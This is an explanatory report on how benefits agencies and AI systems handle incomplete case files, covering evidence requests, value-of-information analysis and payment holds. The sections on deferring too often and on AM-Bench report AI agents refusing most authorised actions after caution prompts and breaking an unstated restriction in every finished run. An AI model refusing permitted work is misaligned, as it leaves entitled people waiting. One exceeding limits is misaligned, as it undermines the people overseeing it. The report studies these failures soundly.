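The 89% result probably would not hold in a real benefits office. The study's insufficient files had facts cleanly removed, while real files contain vague statements, conflicting accounts and facts whose relevance is itself in dispute. The study also covers only one benefit in one state. Although SPEC can find missing facts, it accepts a false statement unless another stated fact contradicts it. It would therefore have accepted an outdated Social Security entry listing a naturalised citizen as a non-citizen.

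The share of incomplete files also affects how reliable SPEC's decisions are. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026), eight Colorado adjudicators worked through past claims from people who had quit their jobs. The adjudicators wanted more information in 87% of the claims. If 870 of 1,000 claims were insufficient and SPEC kept its 89% accuracy, it would decide about 96 of the insufficient claims too early and correctly decide about 116 of the 130 complete ones. More than four in ten of its decisions would then rest on an insufficient file, compared with about one in eight in the original test. The 87% is probably too high for claims in general, since an undisputed layoff may need no follow-up. Still, these figures are a reason to have SPEC draft a list of gaps for an official rather than issue decisions by itself.

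### Confidence scores and the reject option

Many automated systems attach a confidence score to each result. The score estimates how likely the result is to be right given the information in the file. It does not show whether one more fact would reverse the result, so a low score does not necessarily mean that something is missing.

Suppose a model trained on past benefit claims assesses a new claimant. Among 1,000 earlier claimants with matching files, 950 were not entitled, and the other 50 had a medical exemption that the file did not record. The model recommends refusal with 95% confidence, and that score is *calibrated*, meaning that results with a score of 95% are right 95% of the time. But the model can't determine from the file whether this claimant has an exemption, and asking the claimant one question would probably settle it.

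A model can also be uncertain when the file is complete. Experienced officials might disagree about whether a pay cut was unreasonable even with every relevant fact in front of them. A model could reasonably give a score of 55% in such a case, but no further document would help, and somebody has to make a judgement. Default values cause a third problem because the model treats them as ordinary answers, so its confidence may not fall when information is missing.

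A *reject option* lets a system decline to decide when its confidence is too low and pass the case to a person. The threshold can come from a simple comparison of costs. If *p* is the chance that the result is right, *c* the cost of a wrong decision and *d* the cost of referring the case, then deciding automatically has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*. Referral is cheaper when this is more than *d*, which means when

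*p* < 1 − *d*/*c*.

If a wrong decision costs £500 and a referral £50 (both invented figures), the system should refer every case where its confidence is below 90%.

A reject option works well for cases that are doubtful on the recorded facts, provided the scores are calibrated. Raising the threshold normally makes the remaining automatic decisions more accurate but leaves more cases for staff. The reject option does not help the claimant in the example, whose 95% score is above the threshold. A low score also does not show the reviewer which document to request. An organisation with a reject option therefore still needs a checklist of operative facts.

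### Do newer models notice what is missing?

Solving a problem and noticing that a fact is missing appear to be partly separate abilities. In QuestBench, each puzzle lacked at most one necessary fact, and the model had to choose the right question from a list. The best models of early 2025 scored above 90% on school mathematics but no more than 50% on logic and planning. In logic, their scores hardly changed when the researchers counted only puzzles the model could solve once the missing fact was restored. In another test on the planning puzzles, three leading models answered "not sure" less than 5% of the time, though it was the right answer 42% of the time.

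Training models to reason at length did not fix this, and may have made it worse. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that had no definite answer, such as how much of a drug to give a dog of unknown weight. Two reasoning models declined to answer 24% less often, on average, than the models they were trained from. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but then gave a definite answer. An instruction describing when not to answer helped, as it did in Colorado.

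Tests from 2026 have found similar behaviour in newer models. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on computer tasks with and without full information. The agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with full information, 12.5% when the instructions omitted the goal, and 19.4% when they omitted information about the inputs or the setting. Each model ran in four software set-ups. When instructions were incomplete or ambiguous, agents asked for clarification in only about one in ten runs in three of the set-ups, and in about a quarter of runs in the fourth.

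A third type of omission in AM-Bench is closer to an insufficient benefit file. When AM-Bench left out a restriction on what the agent was allowed to do, agents finished the task as often as they did with full information, but every finished run broke the missing restriction. This scoring is harsh, since the agents had not been told about the restriction, but the result illustrates how easily a gap can go unnoticed when it does not interrupt the work. Similarly, a system can calculate that Anna's eight weeks have run out without needing the reason for her absence.

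Agents that ask questions often ask about the wrong thing. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users gave nine models tasks in their own words, often leaving out requirements. Only 24% of the models' 609 questions were about a requirement the user had omitted. Forcing one model, GPT-6 Astra, to ask a question was not enough to restore its performance. An agency can't solve the problem just by adding "ask if anything is unclear" to a prompt, because the questions have to come from the list of operative facts.

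Conflicts in a file seem easier to detect than gaps. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) reports that models, including GPT-5, handled explicitly contradictory requirements much better than missing information. A system that spots conflicting entries may therefore still miss gaps, and needs a separate test for them.

### When an automated agent should stop

Some AI agents can also act on a case, for example by changing a record or sending a payment. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) name three situations in which such an agent should stop before its next action. The benefit examples in the table are invented.

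| Type of gap | When it arises | What the agent should do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | A required input is missing | Ask for that particular item | The time limit depends on the reason for an absence, and that field is blank |
| Verification | The agent can't confirm something it relies on, or whether an earlier step worked | Make one limited check, then hand the case to a person if doubt remains | A payroll search returned an error, so "no job found" may be false |
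| Authority | The next step is binding or has serious effects, and nobody has explicitly approved it | State the exact action and its consequences, and ask for approval | The agent is about to end an award |

A sufficient file closes only the first two types of gap. Even if the evidence clearly shows that a claimant has moved abroad, the agent may have no authority to stop the payments.

The definition of a specification gap has a weakness, because it counts an input as missing only if the software requires it. The agent will stop when a mandatory field is blank, but not when a relevant circumstance has no field. The Austrian employment model would have passed this check even though it had no input for men's caring duties. The check can protect people only if designers first make the facts that determine the outcome required fields.

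When an agent does not stop, a reviewer needs to know what it assumed. *AgentHabit* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents' behaviour, distinguishes agents that proceed on a stated assumption from agents that treat an unsupported assumption as fact. A reviewer can question "assumed no medical reason for the absence" if it appears in the file, but has no prompt to do so if the agent applied the shorter limit without stating that assumption.

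### Deferring too often

A system can also defer cases that are ready to decide. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested seven models on simulated personnel and computer-administration tasks, of which 120 required stopping and 24 were fully authorised. With no safety instructions, GPT-4o carried out 19 of the authorised actions. After the researchers told it to avoid guessing and to make sure users wanted sensitive operations, it carried out one. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from seven to two, though three other models improved. With so few authorised cases, the rates are rough estimates, but a drop from 19 to one is unlikely to be due to chance.

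A separate software check before each action, which tested for missing inputs, unconfirmed facts and lack of approval, worked better. With this check, all seven models stopped in at least 87% of the cases that called for stopping and still carried out 75% to 92% of the authorised actions. As with SPEC, checking specific conditions worked better than general advice to be careful.

Overall accuracy can hide excessive deferral. In the Colorado test, a system that answered "inconclusive" to every question would have scored 56%, more than any of the four platforms scored with the standard prompt. If 87% of files were insufficient, the same system would score 87% without paying anyone. An organisation should therefore measure accuracy separately for complete and insufficient files, including when it tests a live system by withholding facts.

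Claimants bear much of the burden when a decision is deferred. Magesh and colleagues report that fact-finding on an unemployment claim can take weeks, as officials wait for replies from the worker and the former employer. When claims surged during the Covid-19 pandemic, the share of US unemployment payments made on time fell from 90% to 52%. Each unnecessary question adds to such a backlog and makes other claimants wait longer too.

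GPT 5.2 scored 68% on complete files with detailed instructions. At that rate, 320 of every 1,000 people whose files were complete would get either a wrong answer or a request for unnecessary evidence. The wait is likely to be hardest on new claimants, because a hold does not help them.

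## Choosing what evidence to request and from whom

When missing evidence could change the outcome, a reviewer must decide whether it is worth obtaining and who should obtain it. A payroll search costs an agency almost nothing but misses the self-employed. A letter to the claimant can settle the matter if the claimant opens it and has the documents. The reviewer can use decision theory to compare the two options.

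### The value of information

A decision made under uncertainty has an *expected loss*, which is the average cost of its mistakes. The *value of information* (VOI) is the lowest expected loss from deciding now, minus the expected loss from deciding after the answer arrives. If *a* is the decision, *θ* the truth about the case, *L* the loss and *y* a possible answer, then

VOI = min over *a* of E[*L*(*a*, *θ*)] − Σ P(*y*) × (min over *a* of E[*L*(*a*, *θ*) | *y*]),

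where the sum runs over all the possible answers. A request is worth making when its VOI is greater than its cost, including the delay and the person's effort. Health researchers call the difference the expected net benefit of sampling, as *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* explains.

In the earlier hypothetical example, the travel check flagged 570 people. Of these, 300 were still resident and 270 had moved abroad. Suppose that wrongly stopping a resident's benefit costs £1,000, including rent arrears and the work of correcting the error, and that wrongly paying someone who has moved costs £600. The agency can also search payroll records for evidence of a job in the country. This search clears 180 of the residents, but also 27 of the movers because they still have some pay on record.

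| What the agency does | Residents wrongly stopped | Movers wrongly paid | Total loss | Loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops everyone | 300 | 0 | £300,000 | £526 |
| Pays everyone | 0 | 270 | £162,000 | £284 |
| Searches payroll, pays the 207 cleared, stops the other 363 | 120 | 27 | £136,200 | £239 |
| Gets a true answer from everyone | 0 | 0 | £0 | £0 |

Without more evidence, the agency's best option is to pay everyone, at a loss of £284 a case. The payroll search cuts the loss to £239, so it is worth £45 a case. A fully reliable answer from each person would be worth the whole £284.

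The search has value because it changes what the agency does. With these costs, stopping payment is cheaper than continuing only if the chance that someone has moved is above 62.5%. The chance is 47% across all flagged people, so without the search the agency would pay everyone. With the search, the chance is 13% among the people it clears and 67% among the other 363, so the agency stops paying those 363. If a weaker search cleared only 90 residents and the same 27 movers, the chance among the remaining 453 people would be 54%. The agency would still pay everyone, so the search would be worth nothing, even though it would have changed the estimated chance for every case.

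The value of a perfect answer is also the most that any check can be worth. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* uses this limit as a shortcut for deciding when to end a clinical trial. If even perfect information would not repay its cost, there is no need to work out what partial information is worth. Here, any check of all the flags that costs more than £284 a case can be ruled out immediately.

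The result depends heavily on whose losses the agency counts. If it counts only £100 of the £1,000, because the family bears the rest, stopping everyone seems to cost £53 a case. No question could then seem worth more than £53, and the agency would have little reason to ask any.

The idea of estimating what information is worth before seeking it goes back to a 1961 book by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had AI models use it to decide when to question a user. The model estimates how likely each possible answer is and how much that answer would improve its choice, then asks only if the expected gain exceeds a set penalty per question. Across tasks that included medical diagnosis and flight booking, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative was a confidence threshold, which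 doesn't account for the stakes unless someone resets it for each task. The method relies on the model's own probabilities, but a benefits agency would do better to estimate them from its resolved cases.

### What happens when people do not reply

The £284 figure is based on everybody replying. Suppose instead that people who have moved never reply, and that every resident who replies can prove residence. The agency then has to decide what to do about the people who don't reply.

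| Residents who reply | Silent residents | Loss per case if the agency stops everyone silent | Loss per case if it pays everyone silent | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | £0 | £284 | £284 |
| 80% | 60 | £105 | £284 | £179 |
| 50% | 150 | £263 | £284 | £21 |
| 40% | 180 | £316 | £284 | £0 |

If fewer than 46% of residents reply, the letter is worth nothing, because the lack of a reply is then too weak as evidence of a move to justify stopping payment. At a 40% reply rate, an agency that ended every award where nobody replied would lose £316 a case and would do better to ignore the flags.

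A reminder or a telephone call can therefore be worth more than searching another database. Raising the reply rate from 50% to 80% saves £158 a case, over three times the value of the payroll search. However, the agency has to measure the reply rate among people who turn out to be eligible, which it cannot infer from the overall rate.

### Which source to try first

An agency usually checks its own files first, then asks other public bodies, then third parties such as employers and doctors, and finally the person concerned. Each step tends to take more time and effort than the one before.

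With the invented flags, whether to search first depends on the cost of asking. Suppose the payroll search costs £5 a case, asking a person costs £150, and everyone replies truthfully. Asking all 570 people costs £150 a case. Searching first and asking only the 363 people whom the search does not clear costs an average of £129 a case: £5 for the search, £96 for the questions and £28 for the 27 movers the search misses. Asking the 207 cleared people as well would not be worth £150 each, since even a perfect answer is worth only £78 in those cases. If a question cost £50, asking everyone directly would be cheaper, at £50 a case against £65 for searching first.

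The rules of Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, require a similar order. States run the programme under federal regulations, which the government publishes online in the eCFR. eCFR's *Verifying financial information* requires states to request financial data from other agencies. Under eCFR's *Use of information and requests of additional information from individuals*, a state may require more information from a person only if it cannot get what it needs electronically, or if the electronic data are not "reasonably compatible" with what the person has reported. AHCCCS's *Verifying Non Financial Conditions of Eligibility*, from Arizona's Medicaid agency, also tells staff to check proof from earlier applications before asking the person for any.

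Two income figures are "reasonably compatible" if both are above the limit or both are at or below it. Suppose the limit is US$1,800 a month, and a woman reports US$1,200 while a wage database shows US$1,500. She qualifies on either figure, so the state must accept her claim without asking her about the difference. If the database showed US$1,900, the state would have to ask her to explain. It may not refuse, end or reduce her coverage based on the database match alone. By contrast, in its child benefit pilot, HMRC stopped payments at the same time as it sent out the question.

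States will have to use databases for a harder task from January 2027, when they must start requiring many adults on Medicaid to show that they work, study or volunteer. The *Interim Final Rule with Comment Period* (2026) from CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, sets out the requirement. States must check compliance against existing data before requesting documents, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *CMS Releases Interim Final Rule on Medicaid Community Engagement*. People who are "medically frail" are exempt. *CMS Finalizes Medicaid Community Engagement Requirements Rule*, a summary by the hospital association America's Essential Hospitals, explains that states must look for evidence of frailty in the past 12 months of medical claims before asking the person for any.

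That will spare many sick people some paperwork, but a person is exempt only if they have a qualifying condition and it significantly impairs their ability to comply. A bill for treating depression is decent evidence of the condition but little evidence of the impairment. Someone too ill or disorganised to see a doctor all year will have no claims, so a state that treats the lack of claims as a sign of good health will make its worst mistakes about the people the exemption is for.

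Some facts should be requested from the person first. No database records an intention, such as how long Anna expected to be away when she left. The person may also be the easiest source for a fact that others know only in part.

### The Social Security evidence rule

The US Social Security Administration, which pays disability benefits, has had to turn these choices into instructions for thousands of officials. Its regulation *How we consider evidence* (20 CFR 404.1520b) treats evidence as insufficient when it lacks information the agency needs for a decision. Evidence is inconsistent when it conflicts with other evidence, contradicts itself or is ambiguous, or when medical evidence does not appear to rest on accepted techniques. An insufficient file, as defined at the start, can have either problem.

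Officials first see whether they can decide despite an inconsistency. If they can't, or if something essential is missing, they choose one or more of four actions:

- going back to the doctor or other medical source
- requesting other evidence that already exists
- sending the claimant for an examination at the agency's expense
- asking the claimant or somebody else for information

If none of this works, they decide on the evidence they have.

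The list has no fixed order. Until 2012, officials had to start with the medical source whose evidence was unclear, unless they knew from experience that it would not help. The Social Security Administration's *How We Collect and Consider Evidence of Disability* (2012) dropped that duty. The agency received 59 public comments on the plan, and all the commenters wanted to keep the old order. Many argued that treating doctors know the patient best, and some feared that officials would buy examinations to undermine those doctors. The agency replied that officials would still have to request the doctor's records at the outset. It gave the example of a medical note mentioning that a claimant had gone back to work. The old rule required officials to contact the doctor first, even though the claimant would probably know more about the hours and pay.

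The example supports flexibility, but the commenters' worry was reasonable, since an official free to choose the best source could instead choose the quickest. The agency relied on training and its other rules about examinations to prevent that.

The Social Security Administration's staff instructions, *Evidence Evaluation*, add a test that closely resembles a value-of-information test. An inconsistency is "material" only if it determines whether the claim is allowed or denied, or affects the date the disability began. In one example, a 35-year-old man has knee pain. His family doctor's notes do not assess how he walks, but an orthopaedic specialist found his gait and strength normal. His work history is also too thin to show whether he could return to his old job. The officials do not order an examination, because it would add nothing material. They also do not seek more work history because,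 given his remaining abilities, every applicable rule about other work leads to a denial.

The instructions are designed to favour claimants. Officials must stop gathering evidence once the file supports a fully favourable decision, even if requests are outstanding, but must make every reasonable effort to complete the medical history before any less favourable decision. Under a neutral rule, officials would also keep looking for evidence against a claim, so this rule makes sense only if a wrongful refusal is worse than a wrongful award, or if late evidence seldom overturns a well-supported claim.

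Claimants still bear the risk when missing evidence can't be obtained. If the evidence for a period remains insufficient, staff may not find that the claimant had limitations during that period. In 2012, "every reasonable effort" meant one request to the medical source and one follow-up 10 to 20 days later. A claimant can therefore lose a benefit because a clinic ignored both requests.

In August 2026, by contrast, US Citizenship and Immigration Services issued *Evidence, Requests for Evidence, and Notices of Intent to Deny*, which lets officers refuse an application that lacks required initial evidence without first asking for it. The agency had previously instructed officers to ask. It argued that people had filed incomplete applications to obtain side benefits while they waited, and that chasing missing documents raised fees and delayed other applicants.

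That is a drawback of asking, and the form's instructions usually list the required documents. But the policy alert gives no figure for how many incomplete applications were abusive. An officer who sees a missing birth certificate can't easily tell a placeholder filing from an oversight, and a request would often settle it. Refusing outright is easiest to justify when the file contains almost nothing, and much harder to justify when one page is missing from an otherwise complete application.

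### Testing whether AI systems ask about the right facts

An AI system could draft these requests if it can tell which missing facts would change the decision. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles or assigning nurses. The AI agent gets a short request and incomplete records, while an "operator" knows facts about that day that are missing from the records. The agent can ask questions before it submits a plan.

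Optimisation software works out how much each hidden fact matters by comparing the problem with and without the fact. It finds the plan whose worse result across the two cases is best, then measures how far that result falls short of the ideal. This shortfall is the fact's *regret*, and it is zero if the same plan is best whether or not the fact holds. Unlike the value of information, regret can be calculated without estimating probabilities.

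Many of the facts that matter have a "twin", a similar-sounding fact that makes no difference. In one task, the best route changes because vehicle 1 has to be back at the depot by 10:00, but vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline has no effect on it. A fact can also affect the profit without changing the best decision. In a sweet-making task, a rise in the price of glucose syrup lowers the profit but leaves the best recipe unchanged, so the agent gains nothing by asking about it.

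The table gives the results for the first plan each model submitted.

| Model | Questions per task | First plans that could not be carried out | Facts learned that change the plan | Twins learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% |

When the researchers supplied every fact at the start, only 5% to 28% of first plans were unworkable, so most failures came from facts the models had not learned. The three models that asked regularly learned the important facts only slightly more often than the twin facts. On 17 larger tasks, that difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task and learned 37% of the important facts and 39% of the twins.

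None of the tasks involved a benefit claim, where a statute and official guidance list most of the relevant facts. Those lists should make it easier to choose questions than in an open planning problem. The results still suggest that asking more questions is a poor sign of a good enquiry.

In the same study, 19 volunteers played the operator in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or hinted at a problem without giving the fact needed to correct it, compared with 7% of replies from a standard AI-simulated user. The volunteers had the facts in front of them and were loosely following a script, so claimants may behave differently. But an agency that tests its letters only on simulated claimants will probably overestimate how well they work.

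### When many questions go to one person

Value-of-information analysis treats each case separately, but the people who answer requests have limited time. An employer's payroll clerk may get queries about dozens of former staff, and a supervisor may oversee several AI agents at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026) presents a mathematical model of the supervisor's situation.

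Each agent in the model lacks one piece of information. In each period it can search the records, do work that does not need the answer, or wait. It can also send the supervisor a question in the same period. The supervisor is available only some of the time and answers one question per period. An agent may keep searching after it has asked, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer first.

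Failed searches make further searching less attractive. Let *p* be the chance that the records contain the answer at all, and *α* the chance that one search finds it if they do. After *k* failures, the next search succeeds with probability

*pα*(1 − *α*)*ᵏ* / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)*ᵏ*).

With *p* at 0.6 and *α* at 0.5, the chance of finding the evidence is 30% on the first search, 21% on the second if the first fails, and 14% on the third if both fail. At some point, asking is a better use of effort than searching again.

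Two results are relevant to casework. The first is that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking sooner, because the answer may arrive while it works. A benefits official can similarly send a question on the first day and check the rest of the claim while waiting. The second is that no score calculated from each case alone can always put the questions in the best order. In one example, the supervisor should answer an urgent question before a less urgent one. Adding a third case reverses this order, because the urgent answer is probably in the records and its agent should search them while the supervisor deals with a question that the records probably can't settle.

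Wang and colleagues then built a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. Over 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the best possible, and 18% to 31% below that of three simple rules, such as always asking. They also ran a small trial with AI agents handling purchases, comparing the policy with a version that ignored competition between tasks. The policy reduced costs by an average of 11% when the supervisor was rarely available and searching was expensive, but by little or nothing when the supervisor was always available.

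The model assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct. Benefit records are not always correct, as the 27 movers with pay on record show, so an official should be slower than these agents to withdraw a question when a database seems to have answered it.

### Writing the request

A good request names the gap, explains why it matters and accepts more than one kind of proof. For Anna's twelve weeks abroad, it might read:

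> Our records show that you flew out of the UK on 3 March. They show no return flight before 26 May, but they do not cover ferries or trains. Child Benefit can continue for eight weeks abroad, or twelve if you were away for medical treatment or because of a death in the family. When did you come home? If it was after 28 April, why were you away? One document for each answer is enough, such as a ticket or a hospital letter. If you have nothing like that, please ring us.

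This contains two questions, and Anna can skip the second if she came home within eight weeks. HMRC's actual enquiry letter was 14 pages long.

Telling her about the flight lets her correct the specific error. Otherwise she might send proof of her address, which would not show when she returned. USCIS's *Derogatory Information Unknown to the Benefit Requestor* (2025) similarly requires officers, in general, to describe adverse information in detail if they intend to refuse an application over it and the applicant seems unaware of it. If officers are not allowed to disclose the information, they can ask a question meant to draw it out, but the applicant then has to guess what is wrong.

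Precise wording matters more when a person has only one chance to respond. Under the August 2026 immigration policy, an applicant who sends only some of the requested evidence is treated as having asked for a decision, so someone who misreads one item on a long list may be unable to add it later.

The request should also invite an explanation. Asking "Is this correct?" may get only a "no", like many of the volunteers' replies in Ask2Decide. Medicaid's rule allows a statement that reasonably explains a discrepancy, and permits a demand for documents only where electronic data are unavailable and setting up a data match would not be effective.

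### Burden, privacy and unequal ability to answer

The main objection to evidence requests is that they stop eligible people from getting help. Researchers call the time, effort and stress of dealing with an agency *administrative burden*. Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *New Federal Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Rule Threatens Coverage for Vulnerable Americans* (2026) points to earlier state schemes that made people report their work, and attributes significant losses of coverage to confusion and administrative burden. A value-of-information calculation counts this burden against asking, but an agency can easily underestimate it because somebody else bears it. The agency can also overlook how the burden adds up across requests. Five requests that each seem worth £30 of a carer's time take £150 in total, and four of them may be about facts that no longer matter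 once the first answer is in. Sending the most decisive question first avoids some of this, but makes the wait longer if one answer is not enough.

Checking databases first reduces the burden on people but creates a privacy problem. UK and EU data protection law includes a principle of *data minimisation*, which means using no more personal data than a purpose requires. Agencies that swap whole files to spare people a form can breach this principle, and those people may never see the entry that counts against them. A regulation reprinted by CustomsMobile requires Medicaid agencies to sign written agreements limiting how data may be used before they request any from another agency. Agencies can also share less by making narrower queries. The payroll search needs only a yes or no about recent pay, so the tax authority has no reason to send the employer's name or the amount.

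Requests to the person can be just as intrusive. A bank statement may prove that Anna was in Britain in April, but it also reveals what she buys and whom she pays, and a note from her daughter's school would be enough. USCIS's *Suggesting DNA Testing When Issuing a Request for Additional Evidence* (2026) covers a more extreme kind of evidence, which can expose facts about relatives who have not applied for anything. An agency should never collect data that could not change the decision, because nothing would justify the intrusion. Even useful evidence may be unlawful or unreasonable to demand.

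Average losses also don't show who bears them. Suppose that 200 of the 300 flagged residents find a letter easy to deal with and 90% of them reply, while the other 100 are ill, homeless or not fluent in the language, and 40% of them reply. Then 80 residents don't reply, 60 of them from the second group. If each mistake costs £1,000, stopping the awards of everyone who doesn't reply still minimises the total loss, but it wrongly stops awards for 10% of the first group and 60% of the second. If a mistake costs someone in the second group £3,000, because they have no savings, the losses come to £200,000, more than the £162,000 it would cost to pay everyone who doesn't reply.

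An agency can respond by gathering more of the evidence itself. In the Medicare Savings Programs, which help people on low incomes with their health insurance costs, a state that needs the cash value of a life insurance policy must offer to get it from the insurer. The claimant supplies the company's name, the policy number and permission. Medicaid also requires states to accept a person's own statement, case by case, when documents do not exist or are not reasonably available, for example because of homelessness, domestic violence or a natural disaster. This exception does not apply where the law specifically requires documents, as it does for citizenship and immigration status, which many of the Windrush generation in the UK could not prove on paper.

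## Pausing a case: deadlines, payments in the meantime and unanswered letters

A request for evidence can take weeks to answer, and the person still needs their benefit, job or permit while they wait. A hold on the case protects them only if everyone who could act against them knows about it. A note on the file won't stop software from cutting payments or sending debts to a collector. Designers have to decide who can start a hold, what it blocks and how it ends.

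### The five states of a hold

One way to do this is to give every case one of five states. A case is *open* before anyone has found a gap in the file, and *on hold* while a request is outstanding. It moves to *evidence received* when an answer arrives, to *expired* if the deadline passes without one, and to *decided* when a reviewer settles the outcome. The table gives a workable set of rules, with invented time limits.

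| Change of state | Who can trigger it | What stops and what continues | Which clock runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to on hold | A reviewer, software that finds a gap, or the person, by disputing an entry | Cuts, refusals and debt collection stop; existing payments and database searches continue | 30 days to reply, from the day the request arrives; the organisation's own decision deadline pauses |
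| On hold to evidence received | Whoever sends the evidence | The protection continues | The reviewer has 10 working days to assess it |
| Evidence received to on hold | A reviewer, if a gap that matters remains | The protection continues | A new reply period, for the new question only |
| On hold to expired | Software, when the reply period ends | The protection continues while staff check the address and try another way of reaching the person | 14 days for the second attempt |
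| Expired to evidence received | The person, by replying late | The protection continues | The reviewer's 10 days |
| Evidence received or expired to decided | A reviewer only | The hold ends, and any cut can begin after notice | The time limit for an appeal |

A case with enough evidence on file goes straight from open to decided. Software can start a hold and mark it as expired, but it can't decide the case, because a missed deadline shows only that no answer came in time. The process also needs an overall limit, say 90 days, after which a manager has to decide the case or justify waiting longer.

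### Who bears the loss during the wait

If an agency keeps paying, it loses money on people who turn out not to be entitled. If it suspends payment, people who are entitled go without. Suppose the agency pays *b* pounds a week and needs *T* weeks to get an answer. Let *q* be the chance that the person is not entitled, *r* the share of wrongly paid money that the agency later recovers, and *h* the harm, in pounds, that an entitled person suffers for each pound that arrives late. The expected losses are

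keep paying: *qbT*(1 − *r*)

suspend: (1 − *q*)*bTh*.

Continuing to pay is better when *h* is greater than *q*(1 − *r*)/(1 − *q*). In the invented travel check, 47% of the flagged people had moved abroad. If the agency recovers half of what it wrongly pays, the threshold is about 0.45, so it should keep paying if a pound that arrives late does more than 45p of harm. A late pound may do less harm than that to a family with savings, but it could easily do more than a pound's worth to a family that misses the rent. If 90% of flags were right, the threshold would be 4.5, and suspending payments would usually be better.

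The weekly amount and the length of the wait cancel out, but a long wait still matters because *h* tends to rise as people use up their savings.

Suspending payments also limits how much someone will owe if they turn out not to be entitled, and it removes a motive to stall for people with weak cases. If a criminal has claimed in a stolen name, suspension may not harm anyone who is entitled. But an entitled person can be evicted while payments are suspended, and paying them the missed money later doesn't undo that. The agency also controls much of the delay, and it has more reason to hurry if it has to keep paying in the meantime.

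The US Supreme Court has required a hearing before some benefits are stopped, but not others. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) it required one before an agency ends welfare payments, because a recipient who is still eligible may have nothing else to live on. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) it allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing. The Court weighed the person's interest, the risk of error and how far another safeguard would reduce it, and the cost to the government. Unlike welfare, disability benefits did not depend on financial need, and the Court considered medical reports a fairly reliable basis for a decision.

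An agency can also keep paying for a fixed period and then suspend payments. Since March 2026, HMRC has given child benefit claimants a month's notice before suspending their payments.

### E-Verify, a hold on a job

E-Verify is a US government website that employers use to check whether new employees are allowed to work in the country. It compares details from the hiring paperwork with Social Security Administration and Department of Homeland Security records. If the details don't match, the employer receives a "tentative nonconfirmation". The worker may be unauthorised, or the mismatch may come from a typing error or an outdated citizenship record.

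The E-Verify user manual gives the employer ten federal working days from the mismatch to tell the worker about it and find out whether they will contest it. A worker who contests it has eight working days, from the day the employer refers the case, to call DHS or visit an SSA office. The worker only has to start the process in that time, and the agencies can take longer to finish it. Until there is a final result, the employer may not dismiss or suspend the worker, delay their training or cut their pay because of the mismatch.

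This hold is strong on paper, and it is fairly cheap because the employer gets work in return for the wages. But the first ten days have to cover both the employer telling the worker and the worker responding, so an employer who waits until the ninth day leaves the worker one day to respond.

E-Verify also doesn't clearly separate cases that expired from cases that were decided. A worker who chooses not to contest a mismatch gets a "final nonconfirmation", the same result as one who contests it and loses. If the worker doesn't respond, the employer closes the case and may dismiss the worker.

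Jenks (2025) quotes official figures for the 2024 fiscal year in *E-Verify*, congressional testimony in favour of making the system mandatory. Of about 43.5 million checks, 98.3% confirmed the worker almost at once. The other 729,070 ended as follows.

| Outcome | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed after a mismatch | 72,121 | 10% |
| Not contested | 234,660 | 32% |
| Contested, but not confirmed | 7,323 | 1% |
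| Unresolved or still in process | 414,966 | 57% |

Among the 79,444 cases that ended in confirmation or a failed contest, 91% of the workers were authorised. This doesn't mean 91% of all mismatches were mistakes, because people who know they have no right to work have little reason to contest one. Jenks treats workers who didn't contest a mismatch as generally unauthorised. Most of them probably were, but only if employers passed on the notices.

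In *E-Verify*, the National Immigration Law Center's opposing testimony at the same hearing, Hahn (2025) argues that many employers don't. An official evaluation by the research firm Westat in 2012 estimated that 6% of final nonconfirmations went to authorised workers, assuming that 70% of workers received proper notice. At that rate, the 241,983 uncontested and unsuccessful cases in the table would include about 14,500 authorised workers in a year. Hahn accepts that error rates have fallen since 2012, so the real number may well be lower, but there is no recent independent estimate. Some employers also break the rules by cutting hours or withholding pay during the hold. A worker who wrongly receives a final nonconfirmation has no formal appeal.

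### Three holds that protect less

A *request for evidence* from US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) pauses the decision on an application. Federal regulations give the applicant at most twelve weeks to reply, with no extensions. Any time limit on the agency stops running while it waits. If the missing item was required from the start, the limit restarts from zero when the item arrives. If the applicant doesn't reply, USCIS can refuse the application as abandoned. The applicant can't appeal that refusal but can ask the agency to reopen the case. The request doesn't extend a permit that expires in the meantime.

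Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender that receives an incomplete credit application has 30 days either to give notice of a refusal or to send a *notice of incompleteness*. The notice must list what is missing, set a reasonable deadline for supplying it, and warn that the lender will otherwise not consider the application further. If the applicant replies in time, the lender has 30 days to act on the completed application. If the applicant doesn't, the lender can drop the application without making any finding about the applicant, who can apply again. The rule's weakness is that it lets the lender refuse an incomplete application instead of asking for the missing information.

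Article 18 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a person who disputes the accuracy of their data have its use restricted while the organisation checks it. The UK has kept the same right. The organisation can store the data but can use it only in limited circumstances, such as with the person's consent or for important reasons of public interest. It normally has a month to respond to the request, and must tell the person before it lifts the restriction.

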